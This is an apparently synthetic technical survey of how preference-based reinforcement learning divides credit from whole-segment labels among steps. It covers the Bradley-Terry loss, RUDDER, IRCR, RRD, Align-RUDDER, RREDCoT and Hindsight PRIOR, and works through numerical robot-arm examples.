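# Uneven credit from whole-segment preference labels: methods, learning speed and reward distortion

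## From one preference label to a reward for every step

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains robots, game players and language models from comparisons. A person picks the better of two stretches of behaviour, software converts many such picks into a numerical reward, and a learning algorithm maximises that reward. The algorithm needs a reward for every step, but the person judges each stretch as a whole, so a single pick does not directly show which steps made that stretch better. Working out how much each step contributed is called credit assignment. The standard method treats all steps in a stretch alike and relies on many comparisons to tell them apart, while several newer methods deliberately divide the credit unevenly.

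In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment one step at a time. At each step it observes a state (for a robot arm, the positions of the gripper and the object) and chooses an action, such as a movement of the gripper. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a single number. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Most algorithms maximise a discounted return, which multiplies a reward k steps in the future by γ^k, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37 percent as much as an immediate reward of the same size. A reward is Markovian if it depends only on the current state and action, so hovering above a cup gets the same reward however the arm got there.

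For many tasks, nobody knows how to write down the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. A handwritten reward can also have flaws that only appear during training. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) trained a simulated two-legged walker on its benchmark's own reward, and it reached the maximum score while walking on one leg.

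### The reward-learning loop

Christiano and colleagues developed the deep-learning version of the method. The current policy acts in the environment, and software takes short segments from its behaviour. A person watches two segments as video clips of one to two seconds and records a preference label: the left one is better, the right one is better, or they are equally good. Supervised learning fits a reward model, usually a neural network, to all the labels so far. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the policy on the reward model's outputs. The updated policy produces new behaviour, and the cycle repeats.

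Collecting labels repeatedly during training matters, because when the researchers collected them only at the start, the reward model captured only part of the true reward. On the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which produced extremely long volleys.

Asking people to compare single steps would avoid the credit problem. Christiano and colleagues tried this on simulated robots and concluded that they would have needed significantly more comparisons to get the same results. Longer clips gave more information per clip, though less per frame, and people needed some time to understand what even a very short clip showed. Lee and colleagues also found longer segments more useful than step-by-step feedback on a four-legged walking task. So there is good reason to label whole segments and use another method to divide the credit among steps.

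### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

Write r(s, a) for the reward model's estimate at one step, and R(A) for the sum of those estimates over segment A. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, gives the probability that a person prefers A to B:

P(A ≻ B) = exp R(A) / [exp R(A) + exp R(B)] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))]

The probability depends only on the difference between the two sums. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a difference of 2 gives about 0.88, and 4 gives about 0.98. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

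Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters to minimise the cross-entropy between these probabilities and the labels. For one pair the loss is

L = −[y log P(A ≻ B) + (1 − y) log P(B ≻ A)]

where y is 1 if the person chose A, 0 if the person chose B, and 0.5 for a tie. The sums contain no discounting, which amounts to assuming that the person does not mind when in the clip the good things happen.

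This remains the usual formulation. *PrefO2O* (2026) uses the same Markovian reward, summed over the segment, with the same probability and loss. In *SP3O*, Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) observe that most of the literature assumes this kind of reward, but they doubt that it fits human judgment well. In their example, an evaluator would prefer a segment in which a robot moves towards its goal over one in which it moves away, even if the average distance to the goal is the same in both. A sum of per-step rewards may miss this difference.

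### Why every step gets the same push

Suppose the person chose A. The loss is then L = −log P, where P is short for P(A ≻ B). Let d = R(A) − R(B), so that

L = log(1 + exp(−d))

and its derivative with respect to d is

dL/dd = −exp(−d) / (1 + exp(−d)) = −(1 − P)

Since R(A) is a sum, raising the estimate at any step of A raises d by the same amount. The derivative of the loss with respect to each step's predicted reward is therefore −(1 − P) in the preferred segment and +(1 − P) in the rejected one. Training moves against the gradient, so it pushes every estimate in A up and every estimate in B down equally hard, regardless of what happened at each step. The push is strong when the model gets the pair wrong and fades as P approaches 1.

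For example, a robot arm performs a four-step segment in which it approaches an object, grasps it, carries it and places it. The true rewards are 0, 3, 0 and 1, so the return is 4. The other segment in the pair has a return of 2. The difference of 2 gives a Bradley–Terry probability of about 0.88 that the first segment is preferred. Any other step rewards that add up to 4 would give the same probability, as long as the estimates for the other segment still add up to 2.

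| Reward assignment | Approach | Grasp | Carry | Place | Return | P against a return of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0.88 |
| Equal estimates | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.88 |
| All on the last step | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0.88 |

Every row has the same loss, about 0.13, so the loss on this label doesn't favor any of them. One label can't establish the return of 4 either, because a person gives a choice, not a probability. Showing that the returns differ by 2 would take judgments of the same pair from many people, with about 88 in 100 choosing the four-step segment.

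But the policy trains on the estimates for single steps, not on their sum, and those estimates differ a great deal between rows. A robot that approaches the object and then hovers for the whole segment in effect takes four approach steps. Its true return is 0, but under the equal estimates it earns 4, the same as a robot that finishes the job. *PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a mismatch between training and use, because the labels constrain the learned function only on whole segments, while the policy update uses it one step at a time. *PAWS* instead updates the policy on whole segments too, so it doesn't rely on how credit is divided among the steps.

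### How other comparisons tell the steps apart

The hovering robot also shows how the standard method can recover. Suppose the person now compares the full four-step segment with the hovering one and prefers the full one. Every step is still estimated at 1, so both returns are 4, P is 0.5 and the push is 0.5 per step, upwards in the preferred segment and downwards in the rejected one. Grasping, carrying and placing appear once each, only in the preferred segment, so each gets an upward push of 0.5. Approaching appears once in the preferred segment and four times in the rejected one, so it gets a net downward push of 1.5. If the model stores one number for each kind of step and the learning rate is 0.2, the estimate for approaching falls from 1 to 0.7 and the other three rise from 1 to 1.1.

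Every step within a segment received the same push, but the estimates now differ because approaching makes up a different proportion of each segment. Grasping, carrying and placing still share one value. Separating them requires comparisons between segments that contain them in different proportions, such as two segments that are alike except that the arm grasps in one and keeps carrying in the other. Each such comparison works like a noisy equation in the unknown step rewards, and enough varied equations can narrow down those rewards.

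Real reward models use a neural network that computes all the estimates from shared parameters, rather than storing a separate number for each kind of step. Changing the estimate for one state therefore also changes the estimates for similar states. This helps when those states deserve similar rewards, but it also blurs a short decisive moment, such as the gripper closing, into the steps around it.

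A small set of preference labels doesn't contain enough information to determine the reward for every step. A hundred labels on pairs of 50-step segments cover up to 10,000 steps, but each label records only a choice between two options. Verma and Metcalf (2024), in *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, argue that a large enough dataset can identify a reward function that agrees with people's preferences, but that with too little data the choice among the reward functions that fit is arbitrary. The reward model may then learn the right returns for the labelled segments but the wrong rewards for the steps within them, in which case it generalises badly to new behaviour.

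Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, ran their main experiments on simulated robot-arm tasks with 100 or 200 labels. In a box-closing task, a plain-sum model gave almost flat rewards within each segment, though the true reward varied. In a peg-pulling task, more than 40 percent of steps had a true reward below 0.05, but the model gave most steps about 0.4 to 0.5. They attribute this to the loss, which they say stops pushing two segments apart once the preferred one has the higher sum. However, the gradient shrinks gradually, from 0.5 when the sums are equal to about 0.12 when the preferred segment's sum is 2 higher and about 0.02 when it is 4 higher. It seems more likely that the rewards are flat because the loss pushes every step in a segment equally and there are too few labels.

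### Three points at which uneven credit can enter

A method can divide the credit unevenly in the preference model, through an extra target while fitting the reward model, or after fitting it.

The method replaces the plain sum in the preference model with a weighted one. Each step gets an importance weight w, and the gradient on its reward estimate becomes −w(1 − P) in the preferred segment. If grasping had a weight of 0.6 and carrying 0.1, a label would push the estimate for grasping six times as hard as the one for carrying. Gao and colleagues compute each step's weight from its similarity to an expert's demonstration.

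During fitting, a method can add a second loss to the ordinary preference loss to pull each step's estimated reward towards a target. Verma and Metcalf's Hindsight PRIOR does this with targets derived from the attention of a world model, a network that predicts the next state.

After fitting the reward model, a method can divide the model's score for a whole segment or text among its steps or words before the policy trains on it. This changes only the rewards that the policy receives, whereas weights and extra targets change the reward model itself. RUDDER, a 2019 method for rewards that are known but arrive late, redistributes a return in a similar way.

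### Synthetic labels and human labels

Most experiments on these methods use synthetic labels instead of human judgments. The researchers take a task whose true reward they know, hide that reward from the agent, and have a program answer each query by choosing the segment with the higher true return. These labels are instant, and the researchers can measure the final policy against the true reward. The program adds up the true rewards with equal weight on every step, so the plain sum in the Bradley–Terry model matches how the labels are produced. A person may instead give the steps unequal weight, for example by judging a clip on one memorable moment.

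Christiano and colleagues compared human labels with synthetic ones on simulated robots. Depending on the task, human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, although each human result comes from a single run. But human labels did clearly better on a task with a four-legged "ant" robot, apparently because people were instructed to prefer segments in which the robot stood upright.

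Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built simulated teachers with particular flaws to make synthetic labels more like human ones. One chooses at random according to the Bradley–Terry probability, and another flips 10 percent of its answers. Others skip a pair when neither segment is any good, or call a tie when the returns are close. A short-sighted teacher discounts earlier steps by a factor of 0.9 per step, so the first step in a 50-step segment has less than 1 percent of the last step's weight. A plain-sum reward model, which weights all steps equally, therefore doesn't match how this teacher produces its labels. The algorithms they tested often performed poorly with the teachers that give wrong answers.

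Vision-language models, which take in both images and text, are now another source of labels. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) trains a simulated robot arm with the same alternating loop, but uses a vision-language model in place of the person.

### The benchmarks and PEBBLE

Research in this area often uses two sets of simulated tasks. One of them, Meta-World, has 50 tasks for a single robot arm, such as opening a drawer, pressing a button or moving an object to a goal. The original reward for the pick-and-place task guides the arm to reach for the object, grasp it and move it to the goal, much like the four-step example (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025, *Meta-World+*). Current rewards range from 0 to 10 per step, while the older version went up to about 1,200 on the same task, so returns from different versions are not comparable. Researchers usually report the success rate instead.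 *Meta-World* (2019) typically defines success by the distance between the object and its goal.

*DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018) presents tasks that cover balancing, walking, running and similar skills. Nearly all rewards are between 0 and 1 per step and episodes last 1,000 steps, so the highest possible return is 1,000. The running "cheetah" earns a reward in proportion to its forward speed, up to 10 metres per second. The true reward here comes throughout the episode, whereas in the four-step example it comes at two moments.

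Many of the later methods build on PEBBLE. It starts without labels and trains the policy to visit as many different states as possible, so that the first clips show varied behaviour. It then alternates between collecting labels, fitting the reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss, and training the policy with Soft Actor-Critic, an algorithm that reuses stored past experience. Stored rewards go out of date whenever the reward model changes, so PEBBLE recomputes all of them after each update. With 1,400 synthetic labels on three locomotion tasks, Lee and colleagues matched the performance of Soft Actor-Critic trained on the true reward. Verma and Metcalf used PEBBLE as the base for both Hindsight PRIOR and the methods they compared it with.

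## Decomposing a return by differences in prediction

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) addresses an easier problem than preference learning, because the agent learns its exact return, though only when the episode ends. The method trains a network to predict that return during the episode and rewards each step by the change in the prediction. A step is rewarded immediately if it makes a high return more likely, and gets no reward if it leaves the prediction unchanged. Later methods also replace one late reward with many earlier ones, but they use other rules to divide it among the steps.

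### Why delayed reward slows learning

Many reinforcement learning algorithms estimate Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected return from taking that action and then following the policy. Both standard ways of estimating Q-values work poorly when the whole reward arrives at the end of an episode.

Temporal-difference learning moves each estimate a fraction α of the way towards the immediate reward plus the estimate for the next step, so the effect of a final reward moves back only one step per episode. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that, if all estimates start at zero, the estimate i steps before the last one is first updated after at least i episodes, and that this update equals α^(i+1) times the reward. With α = 0.1, the first update three steps before the end is one ten-thousandth of the reward. The estimates therefore stay biased towards their starting values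 for a long time. Eligibility traces pass a reward back over many steps at once, but in an undiscounted task its effect is multiplied by λ at each step. With λ = 0.9, about 0.5 percent remains after 50 steps.

Monte Carlo estimation avoids this bias by averaging the complete returns that followed an action, but each return also includes the effects of every random event later in the episode. If returns have variance σ², the average of n of them has variance σ²/n, so noisy returns take many episodes to average out. Arjona-Medina and colleagues give the example of a shop that repairs and sells watches and wants to know whether one brand is worth repairing. Bad weather makes some deliveries more expensive regardless of brand, which adds noise to the total cost per watch. If the shop can recognise and exclude the weather delays, and can add the brand's usual packing cost to the repair bill, it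 only has to average the repair bills.

### The algorithm step by step

The predictor in RUDDER is an LSTM (long short-term memory), a neural network that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a memory of earlier items. The agent first collects complete episodes and their returns. A buffer stores episodes with unexpected rewards, and training samples those with larger prediction errors more often. The LSTM learns to predict the final return after every step of an episode, with the most weight on the last prediction.

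Write g₁, g₂, … for the predictions after each step of an episode with n steps, and G for its actual return. The shares are

h₁ = g₁, and hₜ = gₜ − gₜ₋₁ for every later step.

Adding up these shares cancels every prediction except the last, which leaves gₙ. RUDDER then adds a correction of G − gₙ after the final step, which brings the total to G. The policy trains on the shares and the correction instead of the original reward.

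In the four-step robot-arm example, suppose the agent sees only the return of 4 at the end, and the LSTM has learned from many earlier attempts.

| | Approach | Grasp | Carry | Place | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward (hidden) | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Predicted return after the step | 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4 | |
| Share | 1 | 2.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 4 |

An average attempt earns a reward of 1, so the prediction is 1 before the arm moves, and the approach doesn't change it. The first step gets a share of 1 because there is no earlier prediction to subtract. A successful grasp raises the prediction to 3.5, since it brings a reward of 3 and, in this example, an even chance of a further 1 for placing the object. The grasp therefore gets a share of 2.5. Placing the object gets only 0.5, because the prediction already included the other 0.5. The shares differ from the true rewards because they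 measure changes in the network's prediction, which includes rewards that a step makes more likely but doesn't itself bring.

If the last prediction had been 3.6, the shares would have added up to 3.6, and the correction would have been 0.4. In some experiments Arjona-Medina and colleagues spread the correction equally, which here would add 0.1 to each step. They also considered integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, two general methods for measuring how much each input contributes to a network's output. They preferred differences in prediction because the other two use later steps to assign credit to earlier ones, which can make the rewards noisier.

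### What makes a redistribution optimal

Arjona-Medina and colleagues call a redistribution optimal if the expected sum of the rewards still to come is zero after every step. They prove that this is equivalent to a condition on the shares. With q for the Q-values of the original, delayed problem under the current policy, the expected share of a step must be

q(sₜ, aₜ) − q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁).

An LSTM that predicts the expected return perfectly produces exactly these differences. In the example, a prediction of 1 before the grasp is correct if the arm succeeds in two out of seven attempts and gets a return of zero in the rest. The reward is then 2.5 for success and −1 for failure, which averages to zero over the seven attempts.

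The agent no longer has to look ahead when the redistribution is optimal. Its new Q-value for an action is the average immediate share, which equals the old Q-value minus an amount that depends only on the state, so the action with the highest average share also has the highest original Q-value. Network errors make the redistribution less than optimal, but Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that any redistribution that preserves each episode's return keeps the same optimal policies, so in theory the errors only slow learning.

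The shares are generally not Markovian. Suppose the arm can reach the same position above the object by a safe movement or by a risky one that often knocks the object over. The prediction might be 3 during the safe movement and 1 during the risky one. If the movement succeeds and the arm then makes the same grasp from the same position, the prediction rises to 3.5 either way, so the grasp earns 0.5 after the safe movement and 2.5 after the risky one. A Markovian reward can't take both values, because the state and action are the same. The proof shows more generally that if rewards were Markovian, the rewards at the next step would have to average to zero from every possible preceding state and action. When the preceding steps lead to sufficiently different mixtures of next steps, only rewards of zero satisfy this, but the return has to appear somewhere in the rewards. Arjona-Medina and colleagues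 therefore let the reward depend on the previous state and action as well as the current ones.

### Explaining away and spurious rewards

A network can predict the return accurately and still credit the wrong step. The last camera frame of a successful episode shows the object at its goal, so the LSTM may learn to read the return from that frame and ignore the grasp. Its predictions might then be 1, 1, 1 and 4, which gives shares of 1, 0, 0 and 3 and puts most of the reward back at the end. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this explaining away, because later states explain the return instead of the actions that caused it.

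To fix this, they feed the LSTM the differences between consecutive states. In their example, an agent needs a key to open a door, and one bit of the state shows whether it holds the key. The bit stays on in every later state, but the difference is non-zero only when the agent picks up the key. The LSTM has to store that event to predict the return, so its prediction changes at that moment and the reward is assigned to picking up the key. This relies on the differences being independent of one another, because otherwise a later difference could reveal an earlier event. On Atari games, they gave the LSTM the current frame as well as the difference between consecutive frames, which leaves some room for explaining away. They also trained the LSTM to forecast its own prediction ten steps ahead, to move credit towards earlier events.

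Prediction errors can also reward steps that did nothing. If the prediction drifts from 3.5 to 3.7 while the arm carries the object, carrying gets a reward of 0.2. A network without memory is prone to this because it makes a fresh prediction from each state. An LSTM tends to keep the same prediction until it stores something new, and its errors at neighbouring steps are similar enough to mostly cancel when the predictions are subtracted. Arjona-Medina and colleagues still warn that redistribution "may introduce disturbing spurious reward signals". They also doubt that RUDDER helps when rewards aren't delayed, since the LSTM takes extra time to train, and report that it has trouble with very long sequences.

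### Experiments on artificial tasks and Atari games

Arjona-Medina and colleagues designed three artificial tasks, each built around a weakness of a competing method. They varied the reward delay and counted how many episodes each method needed to reach 90 percent of the best expected return, over 100 trials.

In the first task, an agent on a 31-by-31 grid can defuse a bomb or run away. Each move towards the bomb gives a small negative reward and each move away gives a small positive one, but reaching the bomb gives a reward of 1,000 at the end with probability one half. Temporal-difference learning has to propagate that late reward back through the steps with small immediate rewards. In the second task, the agent chooses once between two branches of a tree. The random moves that follow add their own amounts to the final reward, which makes Monte Carlo estimates noisy. In the third, the agent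 should move up and then right, which gives a reward of −50 immediately and 150 after 20 moves, while any other start gives 50 immediately. This task tests potential-based shaping, which adds the change in a function of the state to each reward.

RUDDER needed significantly fewer episodes than all competing methods at every delay tested, and its lead over temporal-difference learning grew exponentially with the delay. These results support the theory about delay, but they come from small problems that the researchers designed to demonstrate it.

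The Atari results were more mixed. The researchers added RUDDER to PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard policy-training algorithm, and compared it with a baseline of PPO alone on 52 games, with three runs per game. They tuned the settings for the baseline and gave it the same exploration strategy. RUDDER learned faster on 32 games and the baseline on 20. RUDDER had the higher final score on 29 and the baseline on 23. If a coin toss decided each game, a split at least this uneven would come up about half the time, so the final scores don't show a general advantage. The gains were clearer on four games that the researchers selected for their delayed rewards.

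| Game | PPO, final score | With RUDDER | Researchers' description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 56.3 | 192 | Delayed reward |
| Seaquest | 1,616 | 4,770 | Delayed reward |
| Solaris | 616 | 1,827 | Delayed reward |
| Venture | 820 | 1,350 | Delayed reward |
| Hero | 32,383 | 15,068 | Spurious rewards |
| Q*bert | 28,763 | 16,631 | Overfitting to the first levels |
| Double Dunk | −0.3 | −5.1 | Explaining away |

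In Bowling, the player receives points only at the end of a turn, which lasts more than 200 frames, and RUDDER moved this reward to the actions that steered the ball. In Seaquest, it rewarded surfacing for oxygen. But on Hero and Double Dunk, the two problems described above outweighed any benefit, even with the difference inputs and the LSTM's memory.

### Equal shares and random subsets

RUDDER depends on a second network that predicts returns well. *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing* (Gangwani, Zhou and Peng, 2020) showed that an agent can learn from delayed rewards without such a network. Its method, IRCR (Iterative Relative Credit Refinement), credits every step of an episode equally with the episode's return, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The reward for an action in a state is the average of this credit over all earlier episodes that contained that action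 in that state.

Giving every step in an episode equal credit can still produce different rewards for different steps. Suppose the arm completes the task in one episode, for a return of 4, and only approaches and hovers in another, for a return of 0. Approaching occurs in both, so its reward is 0.5 after rescaling, while grasping, carrying and placing each get 1. The ordinary preference loss separates steps in much the same way, and like that loss, IRCR needs more varied episodes to separate grasping from carrying. In continuous tasks, the exact same state and action rarely recur, so IRCR gives each step the rescaled return of its own episode, and the network that estimates Q-values averages over similar states.

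Gangwani and colleagues tested IRCR on simulated locomotion tasks in which they withheld all reward until the last step. The Soft Actor-Critic algorithm learned nothing useful from the late reward alone, but with IRCR it learned faster than every method they compared it with. One of those methods predicted the return with a Transformer network and divided it among the steps, but they had results for it on only some of the tasks. They did not run RUDDER itself.

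Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, did make that comparison. Their method, RRD, learns a Markovian reward r(s, a) whose sum over an episode should match the return. The direct way to fit it is to minimise the squared error

(G − Σ r(sₜ, aₜ))²

but with 1,000 steps per episode this is expensive. RRD instead picks K of the T steps at random, adds up their estimated rewards and multiplies by T/K to estimate the total. Ren and colleagues prove that the expected loss equals the direct loss plus a penalty:

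T² × (variance of r within the episode) × (1/K) × (1 − (K − 1)/(T − 1))

The penalty favours equal rewards. For the true rewards 0, 3, 0 and 1, the variance is 1.5, and the penalty is 24 with K = 1, 8 with K = 2, about 2.7 with K = 3 and zero with K = 4. Four equal rewards of 1 have no penalty at any K. So K = 1 amounts to IRCR's equal sharing up to a constant factor, K = T is plain return decomposition, and values in between mix the two.

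RRD and RUDDER also estimate different quantities. With enough varied data and no penalty, return decomposition should recover the true rewards of 0, 3, 0 and 1, but the agent must still learn that a grasp leads to a later reward for placing. RUDDER's shares of 1, 2.5, 0 and 0.5 already account for this expected later reward.

On locomotion tasks of up to 1,000 steps, with 30 runs per task and K = 64, RRD generally learned faster and reached better policies than RUDDER or IRCR. Ren and colleagues attribute RUDDER's weaker results to the difficulty of predicting returns far ahead and to its need for fresh data from the current policy. Removing the penalty made RRD worse on most tasks, so some pressure towards equal shares helped. IRCR is a rough control for uniform credit, and RRD's advantage over it suggests that where credit was placed also mattered. However, the original rewards in these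 tasks come at nearly every step, mostly for moving forward, so dividing the return smoothly comes close to reproducing them. The comparison is weaker evidence about tasks with one or two decisive moments, for which RUDDER was designed.

### Alignment with demonstrations

RUDDER's LSTM must be trained on many episodes, including successful ones, and on a hard task an agent may almost never succeed by chance. *Align-RUDDER* (Patil, Hofmarcher and colleagues, 2022) replaces the LSTM with sequence alignment, which biologists use to find the parts that related proteins share. The method groups changes of state into a small set of events, aligns matching events across a few expert demonstrations, and builds a profile of the shared sequence. Any new sequence can then be scored by how well it matches the profile, with rare events given more weight. Each step's share of the return is the change in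 this score, scaled to the size of the demonstrated returns, and a final correction again makes the shares add up exactly to the return.

Patil and colleagues compared the two predictors on a small task in which an agent must collect a key and open a chest. They trained each on 2, 5 or 10 episodes and counted a key event as detected if its share of the return was above the episode's average. Alignment detected 96 percent of the key events and the LSTM detected 46 percent. They also tested Align-RUDDER in the video game Minecraft, where mining a diamond requires a long chain of intermediate steps. It mined a diamond, "though not frequently".

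The rule rewards resemblance to the demonstrators. An agent that finds a different route to the goal still receives its full return, but most of it arrives in the correction at the end, and that part is as delayed as before. Gao and colleagues' importance weights for preference labels also depend on what an expert happened to do, because they are based on similarity to the expert's demonstration.

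### Redistribution along a reasoning trace

Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *RREDCoT*, apply RUDDER's rule to language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Training often checks only the final answer, and the widely used algorithm GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) gives every token of the reasoning an equal share of the credit. RREDCoT splits the reasoning at markers such as line breaks, then merges neighbouring pieces where the model was least uncertain about what to write. After each piece, the same model computes the probabilities of the correct answer and of a reference solution. The changes in these two probabilities determine the piece's share of the credit. The language model replaces RUDDER's LSTM as the predictor and doesn't have to generate any extra text.

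After 500 steps of training with RREDCoT, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters scored 90.8 percent on problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. It scored 85.0 percent when trained with GRPO and 69.2 percent before training. RREDCoT also scored higher than GRPO on the 2026 AIME (47.5 percent versus 44.2 percent) and by about two points on two other mathematics tests. It scored lower on the 2025 AIME (58.3 percent versus 60.0 percent), a difference of 4 answers out of 240. RREDCoT runs used 1.5 to 2 times as much computation as those without redistribution, so GRPO could have trained for longer with the same amount of computation. RREDCoT also needs a reference solution, or at least a correct answer that the model has found itself.

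RREDCoT rescales the shares instead of applying an end correction. In the main experiment, Ielanskyi and colleagues divided each change by the sum of all the changes' absolute values, so the shares add up to one only if every piece raised the probabilities. Changes of 0.6 and −0.2 become shares of 0.75 and −0.25, which add up to 0.5. In a smaller experiment they used a softmax, which guarantees a total of one but gives even a harmful piece a positive share.

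Ielanskyi and colleagues also tested methods that measure how strongly each piece influenced the model's output without using the correct answer. Two of these methods agreed closely with each other, whereas RREDCoT agreed best with estimates made by directly sampling how often the model succeeds from each point. They suspect that explicit weights based only on influence, including attention weights, would add little, because ordinary gradient training already favours influential tokens.

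### From observed returns to preference labels

All of these methods start from an observed result, such as a game score or a checked answer. A preference label gives only a choice, which may be mistaken, so a method that uses RUDDER's rule must estimate the return before dividing it. It could fit a model to the labels with the Bradley–Terry loss, treat the model's score for a whole segment as the return, and take differences between the model's predictions along the segment, much as a method called RED does for text.

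RUDDER's correction is much less useful when the return is estimated. It compensates for the LSTM's error by making the shares add up to the supplied return, which is the true total only if the return was observed. If the model scores the four-step segment at 6 when the true return is 4, the shares add up to 6, even if the method identifies the grasp perfectly.

Preference labels also leave the size of the returns uncertain. Adding 10 to both segments' scores doesn't change the Bradley–Terry probability, and under RUDDER's rule the extra 10 would all go to the first step. When the labels always favour the segment with the higher return, widening the gap between the scores keeps lowering the loss, so the gap depends partly on how long training runs. The order of the segments doesn't determine the spacing between their scores either. Scores of 0, 3.5 and 4 rank three segments the same way as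 true returns of 0, 2 and 4, but they imply quite different credit for the steps that distinguish the segments.

Labelled segments are short, which limits the benefit further. RUDDER's main advantage is that it can move a reward back over hundreds of steps to its cause. A model trained on one- or two-second clips predicts only the return within the clip. If a clip ends just after the grasp, the predicted return doesn't include the later reward for placing the object, so a difference in predictions can't credit the grasp for that reward.

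RRD's return decomposition is closer to preference learning. The standard preference-based reward model also sums a Markovian reward over a segment, but it is trained on comparisons instead of with a squared error. Ren and colleagues name preference-based reward modelling as a possible extension of their method. Using random subsets of steps would again favour equal rewards, but the strength of this effect would vary between pairs because the curvature of the Bradley–Terry loss is P(1 − P). The curvature is 0.25 when P is 0.5 and about 0.1 when P is 0.88, so the effect would be strongest for pairs with P close to 0.5.

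Errors are also harder to detect with preference labels. RUDDER compares every prediction with a known return, and on Atari the researchers kept training the LSTM until its redistribution was good enough on recent samples. A segment in a preference pair has no known return, so researchers can only check whether the model ranks the two segments in each pair correctly.

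## Using a world model's attention to set reward targets

Hindsight PRIOR (Verma and Metcalf, ICLR 2024) takes the reward model's current prediction of a segment's return, which is never observed, and divides it among the steps. It sets each step's share according to how much attention a world model gives that step when predicting later states. The shares serve as reward targets in an extra loss added to the usual preference loss.

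RUDDER credits a step for changing the predicted return. The world model in Hindsight PRIOR never receives a reward or a preference label, so its attention weights can show that a step helped predict what came next, but not whether the step was good or bad.

### How the world model produces importance weights

Verma and Metcalf adapted their world model from the one in *Transformer-based World Models Are Happy With 100k Interactions* (Robine, Höftmann and colleagues, 2023). The original learns from Atari games and generates simulated play for training a policy. It predicts the next state, the reward and whether the episode will continue. Verma and Metcalf removed the last two outputs because the reward function is still changing while the world model trains. They also replaced the game images with a list of numbers describing the robot and the objects.

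The network's encoder first compresses each state into a short code. The encoder trains during the policy's initial exploration and then stays fixed. The part that predicts the next code retrains every 2,000 steps on the stored experience that also supplies the segments for labelling, so the method needs no extra interaction with the environment.

The predicting part is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It reads the segment as a sequence of alternating states and actions. Each layer takes a weighted average of information from the current entry and all earlier ones. The weights in this average, called attention weights, are non-negative and add up to 1. Training adjusts them to help the network predict the next state.

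To get importance weights, Verma and Metcalf feed a labelled segment into the transformer one step at a time. When it has read the last step and predicts the state that follows, they record the attention weights in all L layers. The importance weight of step t is

wₜ = (1/L) × Σ (attention to sₜ + attention to aₜ),

where the sum runs over the layers. The word "hindsight" in the name refers to this order of events, since the weights are available only after the whole segment. Because they come from the last prediction alone, they measure how much each step helped to predict the state just after the segment. A step that was decisive for the middle of the segment can still have a low weight.

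### The reward target and the extra loss

With R for the segment's predicted return, the reward target for step t is wₜR. The extra loss is the mean squared difference between the estimates and the targets over the T steps,

L_prior = (1/T) × Σ (rₜ − wₜR)²,

and the reward model minimises the preference loss plus λ × L_prior. The weights thus stay outside the preference model, which still uses the plain sum, whereas Gao and colleagues put their demonstration-based weights inside it.

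Suppose the reward model estimates a reward of 1 for every step of the robot-arm segment, and the world model produces weights of 0.1, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3.

| | Approach | Grasp | Carry | Place | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current estimate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Importance weight | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Reward target | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 4 |
| Squared difference | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 1.76 |

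The mean squared error is 1.76 / 4 = 0.44. If training treats the targets as fixed, the derivative of this error with respect to each estimate is half the difference between the estimate and its target, which gives 0.3, −0.5, 0.3 and −0.1. Training therefore lowers the estimates for approaching and carrying and raises those for grasping and placing. The four derivatives add up to zero, so if the model stored a separate number for each step, the extra loss would move credit between steps without changing the return. The preference loss pushes all the steps of a segment equally, so it changes only the return.

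If training adjusts the targets too, through the predicted return in them, it can also reduce the extra loss by shrinking all the rewards. The squared error scales with the square of the rewards, so reward estimates one tenth as large would cut it from 0.44 to 0.0044.

This dependence on scale also makes λ hard to interpret. Verma and Metcalf set it to 1,000 on Meta-World and 5 on DeepMind Control to bring the two losses to a similar size. In the example, the extra loss would add 2.2 to the total with λ = 5 and 440 with λ = 1,000. The preference loss on the pair discussed earlier adds 0.13. If the rewards were a tenth as large, the extra loss would add 4.4 with λ = 1,000.

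### What the extra loss leaves open

The extra loss doesn't measure whether a segment is good or bad. If every reward estimate is zero, the predicted return and all the targets are zero, so the extra loss is zero too. It is also zero for any other set of rewards proportional to the weights, whether the return is 4, 400 or −4. Only the preference labels can rule out these solutions, and when Verma and Metcalf made λ very large, the reward model learned nothing useful.

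No weight is negative, so every target in a segment has the same sign as the predicted return. Suppose the arm approaches the object, grasps it, drops it and then pushes it to the goal, with true rewards of 0, 3, −2 and 1. The return is 2, so the drop gets a positive target even if the reward model has learned these values exactly. The drop may also get a large weight, because it strongly affects where the object goes next. With a weight of 0.5, its target would be 1, and the extra loss would pull the model's estimate up from −2 towards 1.

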